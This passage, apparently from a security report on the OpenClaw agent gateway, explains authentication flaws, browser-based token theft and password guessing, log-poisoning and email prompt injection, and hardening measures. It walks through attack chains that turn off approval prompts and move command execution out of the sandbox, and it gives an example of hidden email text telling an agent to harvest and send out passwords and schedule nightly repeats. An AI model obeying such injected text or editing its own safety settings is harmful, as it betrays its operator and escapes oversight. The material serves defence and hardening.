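OSV's *CVE-2026-28472* (2026) describes an earlier flaw in the handshake. Versions before 2026.2.2 skipped the device identity check whenever a token was present, without checking that the token was valid. An attacker could avoid pairing by putting any value in the token field. OSV lists a severity score of 9.8 out of 10.

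In the second case, a client that knew the shared secret could present an unpaired device and request `operator.admin` before anyone approved the device. According to OSV's *GHSA-553v-f69r-656j*, this affected versions 2026.2.22 to 2026.2.24. The request could carry a valid signature, but this only proved that the client had a key, not that the operator had approved it.

OpenClaw now clears the scopes requested by most clients that connect without a device identity. One exception still relies partly on a client-supplied name. An internal helper that identifies itself as `gateway-client` can keep its scopes without pairing, but only if it connects over direct loopback and, according to the May documentation, uses the shared secret. This gives an attacker little extra access, because anyone with the shared secret already has full operator access through the web endpoints.

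The gateway also has to track a client's authority as its request passes through other parts of the program. A client doesn't need `operator.admin` to send a chat message, but the message can contain a slash command that changes settings. OSV's *GHSA-94pw-c6m8-p9p9* describes a missing check on one such command, which edits the lists of people allowed to message the agent. A client with only write scope could use the command to change those lists, although changing them directly required `operator.admin`. An attacker could have used this to add their own messaging account and keep access after losing the gateway credential.

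GitLab's *GHSA-hw9r-h9mr-4jff* (July 2026) describes a related error. If a chat request inherited a route to an outside messaging service, OpenClaw could treat the request as a command from that service and skip the scope checks for gateway clients. The gateway authenticated the client correctly, but the command handler applied the rules for a different kind of caller.

### How roles limit a person's scopes

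When a gateway has several users, it may need to limit the person as well as the device. OpenClaw's named roles set a maximum, and the gateway combines this with the person's other permissions:

effective scopes = (device scopes ∪ identity grants) ∩ session limit ∩ role limit

The device scopes come from the pairing record. Identity grants are extra scopes that the configuration gives to a verified person, and the session limit is an optional cap that the proxy sets. The union (∪) combines permissions, and each intersection (∩) keeps only those in both sets.

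Suppose Ana's laptop has `operator.write` and her identity grant adds `operator.admin`, but her role permits only `operator.read`. With no session limit, she gets `operator.read`, because admin includes read and her role excludes everything else. If the administrator later raises her role's limit, she gains only the permissions her device or identity grant already supports.

Device tokens would let people bypass role limits, because a token identifies a laptop and not the person using it. On gateways with roles, OpenClaw therefore doesn't issue reusable device tokens to operators who log in with a verified identity. Shared-secret access still works as before, so a teammate who knows the secret may be able to bypass roles. A team that depends on roles should not share that secret with its members.

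### People who write through messaging services

Someone who messages the agent over Telegram never connects to the gateway, so they don't have a device key or a scope. Instead, the channel adapter checks them against an allowlist, which serves much of the same purpose as the handshake does for a laptop.

A check on who may instruct the agent fails if it relies on something the sender can change. Nextcloud Talk, a chat service, gives each account a permanent identifier and a display name, and OpenClaw accepted a match on either. If the operator had admitted `alice`, any user of that Nextcloud server could change their display name to `alice` and give the agent instructions.

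Telegram usernames had the same problem, because a trusted contact can give up a username and a stranger can claim it later. Suwansathit and colleagues found 13 advisories with this cause across Telegram, Google Chat, Discord, Matrix and other services. OpenClaw's tests for the Telegram adapter had included username matching as correct behaviour.

OpenClaw fixed this by matching only permanent account identifiers. It also added a tool that replaces each Telegram username in an existing allowlist with the account's numeric ID. The tool looks up whoever holds the username at that moment, so if a stranger has already claimed it, the stranger's account would be permanently allowlisted. Operators should check the results with their contacts.

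In May 2026, operators could still use the `dangerouslyAllowNameMatching` setting to turn name matching back on for several services, including Discord, Slack and Microsoft Teams. Names are easier to read and type than long numbers, but that convenience isn't worth letting a stranger run commands.

A permanent identifier is also useless if an attacker can forge the whole message. Many services deliver messages through a webhook, a web request to an address the operator has set up. Ten advisories concerned adapters that didn't properly check the signature on these requests. The repaired adapters verify the signature with a secret shared with the messaging service.

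Suwansathit and colleagues argue that a single shared function for identifying senders would have prevented all 13 allowlist flaws. It would have made the rule easier to review, but someone would still have had to specify which field is permanent on each service, and the adapter authors got that decision wrong.

An administrator can link a messaging account to a person's gateway profile. If that person's role includes `operator.admin`, the messaging account inherits the owner's authority, and so does anyone who takes over the account. In May 2026, an empty allowlist left slash commands effectively open to everyone the channel admitted, so an empty list may not block everybody.

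### Triggering the agent and being read by it

An allowlist controls who can trigger the agent, but not necessarily whose text reaches the model. Suppose Ben, who is not on the allowlist for a group chat, posts a message there containing hidden instructions. The agent ignores it. But if Ana, who is on the list, replies to Ben's message and asks the agent to deal with it, Ben's text enters the context as a quotation.

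OpenClaw has a separate setting, `contextVisibility`, for filtering quoted messages and thread history. Its default in May 2026, `all`, filtered nothing. The `allowlist` value removes quoted messages and thread history from people who aren't on the list, and `allowlist_quote` does the same but keeps one message that the sender has explicitly quoted.

The strictest value is safer for an agent with powerful tools, but the agent may then misunderstand a conversation because it sees only part of the exchange. In this example, `allowlist_quote` would let Ben's message through because Ana quoted it. None of the values affects web pages or attachments.

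### When permissions change

A device that reconnects with its stored token gets the scopes the operator approved earlier. If it requests more scopes, the gateway creates a new pairing request rather than silently granting them. Without this rule, an attacker with a read-only token could disconnect and reconnect as an administrator.

The person's role can change while such a request is waiting, so OpenClaw checks the role again after approval, before it sends the new token. If an administrator has demoted the person, the gateway denies the request. A request that already exceeds the person's role when it is made never reaches an approver.

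Permission changes also have to apply to work that an agent has already started. When an administrator assigns someone a different role, OpenClaw immediately closes that person's connections. If an administrator's change to a person's identity grants alters their scopes, OpenClaw also revokes the work those grants authorised. Restoring the old grant doesn't restart the work, because a task that someone had deliberately stopped could then resume days later.

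If a guest's role requires a sandbox, sessions created under that role and any child sessions keep the requirement even if the guest later gains more authority. This prevents a task that began with untrusted material from gaining access to the host halfway through.

Access controls have gaps when several people's messages feed into one task. OpenClaw documents one such gap in Codex sessions that have no policy on which models they may use. If certain hooks aren't working, mixed input that the session has already accepted can continue under the recipient's authority after its sender loses access. Once a model has combined two people's requests, the runtime can't easily separate one person's contribution and cancel it.

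### A revocation timeline

Before version 2026.3.31, rotating a device token left existing WebSocket sessions running, according to GCVE's *CVE-2026-41356* (2026). An attacker who had already connected with a stolen token could keep using the gateway after the token was replaced.

The following timeline compares two hypothetical designs. An attacker has copied a laptop's token and private key.

| Time | Event | Check only at connection | Check at each action |
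|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | The attacker connects | Accepted | Accepted |
| 09:10 | The attacker starts a long copying job on the Mac | Job starts | Job starts |
| 09:20 | The operator replaces the laptop's token | No effect yet | Old token loses its authority |
| 09:25 | The attacker requests another command | Command runs | Refused |
| 09:30 | The copying job is still running | Job continues | Job continues |
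| 10:00 | The connection drops and the attacker tries the old token | Refused | Refused |

In the first design, the attacker can keep sending commands for 40 minutes after the operator replaces the token, or longer if the connection stays open. Checking each action stops new commands at 09:20. Closing the connection then has the same effect, as long as the gateway finds every connection that used the old token.

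Neither method stops the copying job, because the Mac has already started it. The gateway would also have to send the Mac a command to end the process. Some files might already have left the machine by then, so revocation complements a sandbox but can't replace it.

The steps in OpenClaw's May checklist for replacing a shared token or password are to set a new secret, restart the gateway, update remote clients and confirm that the old secret no longer works. The restart is disruptive because it closes every connection, but that includes any connection an attacker has open. The operator should also review the paired devices, messaging allowlists and scheduled jobs, because an attacker with enough authority may have added entries that changing the secret doesn't remove.

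### Connecting outward to a vendor's relay

Remote clients need a way to reach a gateway at home. OpenClaw's maintainers recommend leaving the gateway on loopback and connecting to it through Tailscale. A runtime can also avoid accepting outside connections by connecting outward to a relay, a server run by the vendor. The operator's phone then connects to the same relay. OpenClaw's nodes also connect outward, but to a gateway that the operator runs.

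| | Local gateway | Vendor's relay |
|---|---|---|
| Listening port on the operator's machine | Yes | Not needed for remote access |
| Who admits remote clients | The operator's gateway | Usually the vendor's account system |
| Who can revoke access | The operator | The operator, through the vendor |
| What an attacker would target | The gateway and its credentials | The vendor account or the relay |
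| If the vendor's service fails | Local control can continue | Remote control stops |

A relay suits an operator who doesn't want to manage a network, because there is no port to expose by mistake. But the operator then depends on the vendor to authenticate people properly and to deliver their instructions unchanged. The vendor can also read the messages between the phone and the runtime unless they are encrypted end to end.

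The relay's connection stays open too, so it has the same problems with changing permissions and revocation. If the vendor ends a phone's access but doesn't tell the runtime, a task the phone started may continue. The runtime therefore needs its own limits on what a remote instruction can do, even when it trusts the relay to identify the sender.

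## Attacks on the gateway from web pages and the open internet

A gateway that listens only on loopback blocks connections from other machines, but not from the operator's browser. The browser runs scripts from every site the operator opens, and those scripts connect from the gateway's own machine.

Under browsers' same-origin policy, a script from one origin (a combination of protocol, site name and port) normally can't read another origin's responses unless that site permits it. WebSocket connections are an exception: the browser adds an Origin header stating which site the script came from and leaves the server to accept or reject the connection.

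Luz (2026), in *Your Browser Is a Backdoor to Your AI Agent*, compared the main browsers in February 2026. Chrome and Edge had begun to ask the user before a public page contacted the local machine, but the prompt did not cover WebSockets. Firefox's prompt covered them but was on by default only for users of strict tracking protection. Safari blocked unencrypted WebSocket connections from encrypted pages, even to loopback. Because browser protection is uneven, the gateway has to make its own checks.

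### CVE-2026-25253: a link that gave away the token

OpenClaw's control page, the web page from which an operator manages the gateway, used to accept a gateway address from a link. It saved the address, connected to it immediately and sent it the token stored in the browser. According to depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026), an attacker could therefore collect the token by getting the operator to open a prepared link.

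If the gateway listened only on loopback, the attacker couldn't use the token from outside. Mav Levin, the depthfirst researcher who reported the flaw, got around this by working from inside the victim's browser:

1. The operator visits the attacker's page.
2. The page opens the control page in the background, through a link containing the address of the attacker's server. The control page sends its token there.
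3. A script on the attacker's page connects to the local gateway, which doesn't check the Origin header, and logs in with the stolen token.
4. The script turns off approval prompts and moves command execution from the container to the gateway machine.
5. The script runs a command.

The attack doesn't require the operator to type or approve anything. GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw/Clawdbot has 1-Click RCE via Authentication Token Exfiltration From gatewayUrl* (2026) states that the flaw affected any installation where a user had logged in to the control page.

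Levin didn't need a bug in the container for step 4 because the stolen token had the `operator.admin` and `operator.approvals` scopes, which let a client change the gateway's exec policy and sandbox settings. Anyone allowed to use the agent with that token can therefore also remove its limits, which is a reason to separate the two permissions.

Levin told The Hacker News that the sandbox and approvals "were designed to contain malicious actions of an LLM", such as those caused by prompt injection. He said users might wrongly expect them to limit this attack too. Both defences restrict what the model can do to the machine, but this attacker had the operator's authority.

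Version 2026.1.29 fixed the flaw by making the control page ask the user to confirm a new gateway address. Upgrading doesn't cancel stolen tokens, so depthfirst also advised replacing any token that might have leaked.

### ClawJacked: guessing the password from a web page

Luz, of Oasis Security, found a second route that didn't require a stolen token. The attack, known as ClawJacked, combined three weaknesses.

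By then the gateway checked the Origin header, but only for clients that identified themselves as the control page or the web chat. A script could claim to be the command-line client and skip the check. The gateway also exempted loopback connections from its limit on failed logins, which otherwise allowed 10 attempts a minute and then locked the client out for five minutes. It admitted new devices on loopback without asking the operator, so a script that guessed the password could pair itself and gain administrator access.

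The attack worked only if the gateway used a guessable password and the operator opened the attacker's page, according to the GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's browser-origin WebSocket auth hardening gap could enable loopback password brute-force chains* (2026). Installations with a long random token were safe from the guessing step.

In Luz's tests, a browser script made more than 300 guesses a second. Trying all N possible secrets at r guesses a second takes N / r seconds. The table compares 300 guesses a second with 10 a minute, the most an attacker could make without exceeding the normal limit. The token in the table is hypothetical and has 128 random bits, or about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values.

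| Secret | Possible values | At 300 a second | At 10 a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password on a short list of common ones | 100 | Under a second | 10 minutes |
| Password on a large word list | 100,000 | About 6 minutes | About 7 days |
| 128-bit random token | 3.4 × 10^38 | About 3.6 × 10^28 years | About 6.5 × 10^31 years |

The rate limit helps in the middle case, since few people leave a malicious page open for a week. It does little to protect a very common password and is unnecessary for a random token. However, a token isn't always random. Cruz, in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, found in early 2026 that OpenClaw accepted the single letter "a" as either a password or a token.

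OpenClaw's maintainers released a fix within a day of the report. *ClawJacked flaw exposed OpenClaw users to data theft* (Paganini, 2026) gives the fixed version as 2026.2.26, but the advisory and OpenClaw's release notes give 2026.2.25.

### What the repairs cover

The confirmation prompt added in January depends on the operator recognising a wrong address. Automatic validation doesn't rely on the operator, but it needs the right rule. OpenClaw had already restricted one of the agent's tools to loopback addresses and the configured remote gateway. In July, GitLab listed a flaw that let another feature send gateway credentials to a loopback address chosen by the model. Because a loopback address identifies only the machine, a different program listening on another port could receive the credentials.

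Browsers also need to store fewer secrets. Until version 2026.3.7, OpenClaw's Mac app put the shared token and password into the control page's web address, and the page saved the token in the browser, according to the GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's dashboard leaked gateway auth material via browser URL/query and localStorage* (2026).

**Origin checks.** Since version 2026.2.25, the gateway has checked the origin of all direct browser connections, regardless of the client type they declare. This works well against malicious websites because a script can't change the browser's Origin header. A program running outside the browser can send any Origin header, so the check doesn't protect against malware on the machine. It also can't distinguish between two pages with the same origin. The gateway can serve widgets containing scripts written by the agent, and OpenClaw warns operators not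 to let these widgets share an origin with privileged pages.

Every other local service needs the same protection. *CVE-2026-28458* (2026), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes a browser relay that let websites connect over loopback without a token until version 2026.2.1. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-26317* covers OpenClaw's browser control service, which accepted ordinary web requests from malicious sites, allowing them to open tabs or change cookies. The same-origin policy didn't prevent this, because it can stop a script from reading a response without stopping the request itself. Version 2026.2.14 began rejecting cross-site requests that would make changes.

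Since the February fix, the gateway has counted failed password attempts from browsers toward its rate limit, even when they arrive over loopback. Other programs connecting over loopback are still exempt. This prevents local tools from being locked out, but it also lets a malicious local program guess passwords quickly.

In version 2026.2.25, the gateway stopped silently pairing browser clients other than the control page, and a May 2026 release required explicit pairing for browser devices. As a result, a guessed password is no longer enough to connect a new browser over WebSocket, but it still works on the gateway's web endpoints.

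Operators could also switch this protection off. According to Cruz, when people opened the control page from another machine over an unencrypted connection, it did not work and showed an error message with a suggestion to use the `allowInsecureAuth` setting. That setting removed the page's device identity and pairing requirements. GitLab Advisory Database's *OpenClaw has an opt-in insecure Control UI auth over plaintext HTTP* (2026) later classed the resulting access as a vulnerability, but only for operators who had enabled the setting and exposed the gateway without encryption.

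**Proxied requests.** A reverse proxy relays outside requests to a local service. If it runs on the same machine as the gateway, those requests reach the gateway from the loopback address. NVD's *CVE-2026-29613* describes an optional messaging plugin that trusted every loopback request, so requests arriving through such a proxy could bypass its password.

OpenClaw has gradually stopped treating a local address as proof of identity. Since the 2026.3.31 beta, callers on the same machine have had to present the configured token if they connect directly to a gateway set up for a trusted proxy. The May release tightened the checks on which proxies the gateway trusts, and required the control page to pair before a proxy could give it any scopes. The gateway still has to detect that a proxy is there, which is difficult if the proxy doesn't add the usual forwarding headers, because its requests then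 look much like those of a local program.

### Reaching the model through a log file

A network client could once pass text to the model through the gateway's log file without logging in. When a WebSocket connection closed before completing the handshake, the gateway recorded two of its headers in the log. Eye Security's *Log Poisoning in OpenClaw* (2026) reports that the headers could hold almost 14,800 characters and that the gateway did not filter them.

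The attack then depended on the operator making an ordinary request, such as asking the agent why a connection kept failing. When the agent read the log to answer, the attacker's text, recorded from the failed connection, would enter its context along with the genuine error messages, even though authentication had blocked the attacker's client.

In Eye Security's test, the agent noticed the injected text, warned the user and didn't follow it. The researchers couldn't reliably get the agent to act on their instructions. They ran only a small test and didn't try every possible wording, so the results don't establish how often the attack would fail.

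GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw log poisoning (indirect prompt injection) via WebSocket headers* (2026) rates the flaw as low severity. OpenClaw 2026.2.13 shortens the headers and removes control characters from them. A short plain-language instruction could still get through, so the advisory also tells operators to treat logs as untrusted when an agent reads them.

### Which addresses the gateway listens on

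Reports differ on whether OpenClaw exposes its gateway to the network by default. Techzine, covering research by the security-rating company SecurityScorecard, repeated a claim that the gateway listens on every network interface on the machine (0.0.0.0). *OpenClaw in the Wild*, published by the internet-scanning company Censys, described the default as local only.

Censys was right about the default for an ordinary installation. The maintainers' ClawJacked advisory, which covers versions up to 2026.2.24, and OpenClaw's documentation from September 2026 both list it as loopback.

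The gateway now has a different default in containers. A documentation change titled *docs(gateway): document Docker bridge networking and loopback bind caveat* explains that the loopback default made a gateway in a container unreachable through Docker's usual networking. By September, a gateway that detected a container and had no explicit setting listened on every interface (0.0.0.0), although OpenClaw's configuration reference still gave the older explanation. This doesn't by itself expose the gateway to the internet, because the operator also has to publish the port. Docker then opens the port on all the host's addresses unless the operator specifies one.

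OpenClaw's *Gateway CLI* says that the gateway won't listen beyond loopback without authentication. This rule doesn't protect a gateway exposed through a reverse proxy on the same machine, because the gateway itself still listens on loopback.

Many gateways were therefore probably exposed because of choices their owners made. Cruz describes people who rented a cloud server to reach their assistant from anywhere, then selected the network-wide option during setup or put a proxy in front of the gateway.

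### Counting exposed gateways

Published counts differ widely even within the same month.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Method | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Censys | Title of the control page | 21,639 |
| 27 January to 8 February | Cruz | Daily probes of the default port, added up | More than 30,000 |
| 9 February | SecurityScorecard, in Techzine | Title of the control page | 24,034 |
| 9 February | SecurityScorecard, in Techzine | Icon of the control page | 40,214 |
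| 17 February | Eye Security | Shodan, a search engine for connected devices | More than 10,000 |
| May | Cyera | Shodan | About 65,000 |
| May | Cyera | ZoomEye, a similar search engine | About 180,000 |

Censys searched for page titles containing the names Moltbot and Clawdbot a day after the project became OpenClaw, so it would have missed any gateway already showing the new name. Cruz checked only the default port, but counted every gateway seen over 13 days, including those that had since gone offline. SecurityScorecard found 67% more gateways by icon than by title on the same date. The 40,214 instances SecurityScorecard found shared 28,663 network addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*, so the totals also depend on whether instances or addresses are counted.

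SecurityScorecard's running total of exposed instances soon passed 135,000, according to *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster*. The often-quoted figure of 245,000 is the sum of two May counts that Cyera's *Claw Chain* (2026) lists separately. VPN Central's *OpenClaw Chain Vulnerabilities Expose Public AI Agent Servers to Attack* rightly cautions that the search engines can count the same gateways. If the larger count included every gateway in the smaller one, the total would be about 180,000. fanweixiao's *OpenClaw Security Exposure Watchboard* describes a public dashboard that listed 605,904 in June, but the dashboard also promoted a commercial hosting service and is weak evidence.

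All these figures count reachable gateways, meaning hosts on the internet that respond as OpenClaw does. Censys found that most of the gateways it saw required a token. None of these scans gives a reliable number for gateways without authentication, though some certainly existed. Cruz notes that releases before the OpenClaw name allowed operators to turn authentication off entirely, and that people were still installing those versions in February.

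Attackers look for reachable gateways. Cruz quotes the operators of a decoy gateway, who saw the first probes within minutes. Some attackers tried prompt injection, but the more skilled ones ignored the model and tried to bypass authentication or call the gateway's commands directly. MITRE links the few hundred control interfaces found in January to credential access. That link is stronger evidence of harm than a much larger count of pages that only respond to requests.

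Estimates of how many gateways are vulnerable also vary. *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)* reports that 12,812 of 40,214 instances (32%) were flagged as open to remote code execution. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* puts the share at 35.4%, while Infosecurity Magazine reports that 63% of deployments were vulnerable. None of these percentages is a reliable estimate for OpenClaw as a whole, because the running total kept changing and the reports may define "vulnerable" differently.

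An old version number doesn't show that a particular attack would succeed. CVE-2026-25253 required the operator to open a malicious page, and ClawJacked required a guessable password as well. Both attacks worked against gateways that listened only on loopback, which internet scans can't detect.

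## Giving the agent less authority

Repairing the gateway helps keep outsiders from acting as the operator. It does not protect against an agent that follows hostile text while working for the real operator, because that agent already has the operator's authority. Designers can make the system safer by assuming that the model will sometimes obey such text and judging each permission by what an attacker could do with it.

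### Fewer tools for each agent

The model can't use a tool that the runtime blocks. In OpenClaw, a tool profile sets an agent's starting list of tools, and the operator can then allow or deny individual ones. If a tool is both allowed and denied, the denial takes precedence.

OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions*, as of late October 2026, gives three examples: a personal agent with full access and no sandbox, a family agent that can only read files inside a sandbox, and a public agent that can send messages but can't access files or run commands. The personal agent is the weak point. It has the most authority, and it may also read the most hostile text because it is likely to be the one that handles its owner's email and web pages.

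Tool lists don't separate the agents' conversations. Under the default session visibility, the personal agent could later find a stranger's message to the public agent when searching old transcripts. To prevent this, operators have to narrow session visibility and turn off messaging between agents.

Permission to send messages is also powerful. According to the same October documentation, an agent with the message tool could by default write to other conversations and services, so a web chat could lead to a post on Discord. Upgraded installations adopted this default unless the operator had set the option explicitly. Setting both `allowWithinProvider` and `allowAcrossProviders` to `false` confines these messages to the current conversation, but doesn't restrict what a shell command can send.

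### Separate accounts and machines

Running the gateway under a dedicated operating-system account keeps the agent's commands out of the operator's personal files, provided that other accounts cannot access those files. But commands on the gateway machine run under the gateway's account, so they can still read the gateway's data, including messaging logins, model API keys and session transcripts. Protecting that data requires running the commands in a sandbox or on a second machine.

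A browser that is already logged in gives the agent the user's access to every open account, even if the agent never sees a password. OpenClaw therefore recommends a separate browser profile for the agent, without a password manager or synchronisation. For an agent shared within a company, it also advises against signing in to anyone's personal Apple or Google account. This separation is inconvenient because the operator has to copy files across and decide which accounts the agent needs.

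### Narrow credentials and secret brokers

A credential can be limited in what it permits and how long it lasts. Suppose an agent that sorts invoices has a mail token that can read one folder and expires after an hour. An attacker who injects instructions into the agent can't use the token to send or delete mail, and a thief who copies it has at most an hour to use it. The expiry doesn't help much while an attacker is still influencing the running agent, because the runtime will usually renew the token.

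A secret broker is a separate program that holds credentials on the agent's behalf:

1. The agent asks the broker for an operation, such as fetching invoice 204 from an accounting service.
2. The broker checks whether this agent may perform that operation.
3. The broker adds the credential and sends the request to the service.
4. The agent receives the invoice but not the credential.

The second step provides most of the protection, because without it the broker would hide the key from the agent but not limit what the agent could do with it. A broker that only lets the agent read invoices prevents it from changing a supplier's bank details.

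According to TechSpot, OpenClaw 2.0 masks requests for credentials so that secrets don't enter the chat history or the model's context, and it offers an optional broker based on the password manager 1Password. An agent may still be able to read a secret that is kept out of its context. The instructions in OpenClaw's May documentation were to pass secrets through the gateway's environment or configuration instead of the prompt, but under the default exec policy, a command could still read them from the configuration file.

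### A separate reader for untrusted text

OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* recommends having a reader agent, with no tools or read-only tools, summarise untrusted content and pass the summary to the main agent. If text hidden in the content takes over the reader, the reader can't run commands.

A reader agent that summarises untrusted content may copy a hostile instruction into its summary, and the main agent may then follow it. Replacing the free-text summary with fixed fields reduces this risk. For an invoice, the reader agent could return a supplier chosen from a known list, an amount and a date, and ordinary code could reject anything that doesn't fit. An attacker could still supply a false date, but would have no field for written instructions.

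The main agent also must not have access to the reader agent's transcript, which contains the original text. In OpenClaw, the operator can keep session visibility narrow and still permit the main agent to send requests to one named agent and receive its replies, without giving it access to that agent's history.

### Why the agent must not edit its own rules

An agent that can change its own settings can remove all of these limits. OpenClaw's built-in `gateway` tool reads the configuration and, for part of 2026, could also change it. The built-in `cron` tool creates scheduled jobs that keep running after the conversation ends, so a single successful injection could repeat every night.

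OpenClaw reserves both tools for the owner, the sender it recognises as in charge. This stops a stranger in a group chat from using them directly. But OpenClaw's *Hardened baselines* warns that the check applies to whoever started the turn and doesn't make the other text in the context safe. If the owner asks the agent to read an email, the email's author may influence a turn in which the owner-only tools are available.

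The maintainers gave the `gateway` tool a list of settings that the agent couldn't change. VulnCheck's *CVE-2026-45001* (2026) reports that the list left out the sandbox policy, plugin activation, gateway authentication and several other settings. Version 2026.4.20 added them and extended the protection to each agent's individual settings, which could otherwise override protected global ones.

The longer list still had gaps. GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026), the advisory for CVE-2026-45006, explains that OpenClaw's configuration had grown faster than the hand-written list, so a manipulated model could still change settings that affected command execution, network proxies, credential forwarding and the operator's policy controls. The changes were saved to disk, so they survived a restart.

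Version 2026.4.23 introduced the short list of permitted settings mentioned earlier, which covered only prompts, models and group mentions. After that, the agent could no longer change a new setting just because a developer had forgotten to classify it. Even the short list calls for some caution, because an attacker might benefit from switching the agent to a weaker model that is easier to manipulate.

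Exploiting CVE-2026-45006 required a model that had already been manipulated and had access to the owner-only tool. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, listed exploitation as "none" on 11 May, according to VulnCheck's *CVE-2026-45006* (2026).

By late October, the `gateway` tool could no longer write configuration. Agents instead requested changes through a delegation tool, which translated each request into one of a fixed set of operations and checked the requester's authority again before acting. A fixed set of operations is easier to control than free editing of a file. In a restricted session, a person had to approve each change. But sessions had full access by default, and in those sessions permitted changes took effect without anyone reviewing them, even if the agent had been manipulated.

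Protecting the configuration tool also achieves little if an unsandboxed command can edit the configuration file directly. Files in a downloaded project are another possible way to change how the gateway behaves. OpenClaw prevents some of this by ignoring any variable that begins with `OPENCLAW_` in a workspace's `.env` file (a file of settings for programs in that folder).

Safety instructions have the same weakness when they are ordinary files. In their paper on ClawKeeper, Liu and colleagues point out that an attacker could tell an agent to uninstall the skill containing its safety rules. ClawKeeper's plugin stores fingerprints of the configuration and of standing instruction files such as `AGENTS.md`, and flags unauthorised changes but doesn't prevent them. Protection is stronger if the rules belong to a separate account that the agent's commands can't use.

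Installing software can also expand the agent's authority, because a plugin runs inside the gateway. By October, OpenClaw had stopped using its own code scan to block plugins. Operators can set an install policy, a local program that allows, blocks or warns about each plugin or skill. That program needs the same protection from the agent as the rest of the rules.

### The hardened baseline, line by line

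OpenClaw publishes a configuration that operators can copy and then loosen for each trusted agent. The table follows the September 2026 version. The settings for session visibility and messaging between agents weren't in the May version.

| Setting | What it does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| `gateway.mode: "local"` | Runs the gateway on this machine | Everything the other settings don't cover |
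| `gateway.bind: "loopback"` | Refuses direct connections from other machines | Local programs and browser scripts can still try to connect |
| `gateway.auth`, with a long random token | Requires a secret that nobody can realistically guess | Anyone who copies the token |
| `session.dmScope: "per-channel-peer"` | Gives each sender on each service a separate conversation | All senders share the agent's tools |
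| `tools.profile: "messaging"` | Starts from a short list of messaging and session tools | The agent can send messages |
| `deny: "group:automation"` | Removes `cron` and `gateway` | Scheduled jobs that already exist |
| `deny: "group:runtime"` | Removes the tools that run commands and manage processes | Plugins can still start programs |
| `deny: "group:fs"` | Removes the tools that read and change files | Text already in the context |
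| `deny: "sessions_spawn"`, `"sessions_send"` | Stops the agent from starting child sessions or instructing other sessions | The agent can still read some sessions |
| `tools.fs.workspaceOnly: true` | Confines file tools to the workspace if the operator restores them | Everything in the workspace |
| `tools.exec`: `deny` and `always` | Blocks commands outside a sandbox even if the operator restores the command tool | Commands in a sandbox, if there is one |
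| `tools.elevated.enabled: false` | Stops commands from leaving a sandbox through elevated mode | It doesn't create a sandbox |
| `tools.sessions.visibility: "agent"` | Hides other agents' sessions | This agent's conversations with other people |
| `tools.agentToAgent.enabled: false` | Turns off ordinary access between agents | Accounts or files that the agents share |
| WhatsApp `dmPolicy: "pairing"` | Ignores unknown senders until the operator admits them | Hostile text that an admitted sender forwards |
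| WhatsApp `requireMention: true` | Makes the agent respond in groups only when someone mentions it | Other people's text in the conversation |

Several lines overlap on purpose, so that one careless edit doesn't restore full access. To let the agent run a command on the host, the operator has to add the command tool to the profile, remove the denial and change the exec policy.

The baseline relies on the agent having few tools. It doesn't turn on a sandbox, filter quoted messages or restrict where the agent can send messages. An operator who restores the command tool should add a sandbox at the same time.

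### One email under two configurations

Suppose a supplier emails an invoice, and the operator asks the agent to record the due date in `payments.csv`. The email contains hidden instructions to collect passwords from the home folder, send them to a stranger and repeat the search every night.

The table covers the case where the model follows the hidden text. The default column describes an agent with all the built-in tools, no sandbox and the default exec policy. Both columns are based on the tools documented in October 2026.

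| Stage | Default | Hardened baseline | Useful task lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent fetches the email with a mail program | Continues | **Stops**, unless the operator pastes the email into the chat | Checking the mailbox unaided |
| The agent searches the home folder | Continues without a prompt | **Stops**: no command or file tools | Updating `payments.csv`, running scripts |
| The agent sends data out | Continues, by command or message | Commands **stop**, but messages can continue | Uploading reports |
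| The agent schedules a nightly search | Continues | **Stops**: no `cron` tool | Morning summaries and reminders |
| The agent loosens its own settings | Continues for permitted changes, or by editing the file | **Stops**: no file access, and a person must approve a delegated change | Asking the agent to configure itself |

Under the default configuration, the model's own resistance is the only thing likely to stop this attack.

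The baseline protects the passwords but prevents the agent from recording the due date. The operator can paste in the email and get a summary, but must then update the spreadsheet by hand.

The agent could still leak some information under the baseline. It keeps its messaging tools and can read its own conversations with other people, so instructions in a pasted email might cause it to forward one of those conversations. Setting session visibility to `self` and confining messages to the current conversation would prevent most such leaks, but the agent could no longer carry out requests such as "tell Ana I'm running late".

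This job is better split between two agents. A reader extracts the supplier, amount and date, and a second agent adds them to `payments.csv` in a sandbox that contains only that file's folder and has no network access. The hidden text could still cause a wrong date in the spreadsheet, but neither agent could reach the passwords. This takes longer to set up than one agent with every tool, so it makes most sense for recurring jobs.

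### Fixing the plan and tracking the data

A reader agent separates untrusted text from tools, but the operator has to arrange the separation for each job. CaMeL (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025), a research design from Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, builds it into the way the agent works:

1. One model reads only the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program.
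3. When the program needs something from an untrusted document, it calls a second model that has no tools. This model returns a value, such as a date.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may see it, and checks these records against a security policy before every tool call.

In the invoice example, before anything opened the email, the first model would write a program that fetches the email, extracts a due date and adds the date to the spreadsheet. The hidden text can affect the date, but it can't add a step that searches the home folder.

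The records also follow values as the program combines them. If the program builds z from x and y, a simple version of the rule is:

sources(z) = sources(x) ∪ sources(y)

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

A message containing z may go to a recipient only if that recipient is in readers(z). Suppose a supplier may see the invoice but only the operator may see the bank balance. A sentence that uses both may then go only to the operator, even if an attacker gets the agent to address it to the supplier.

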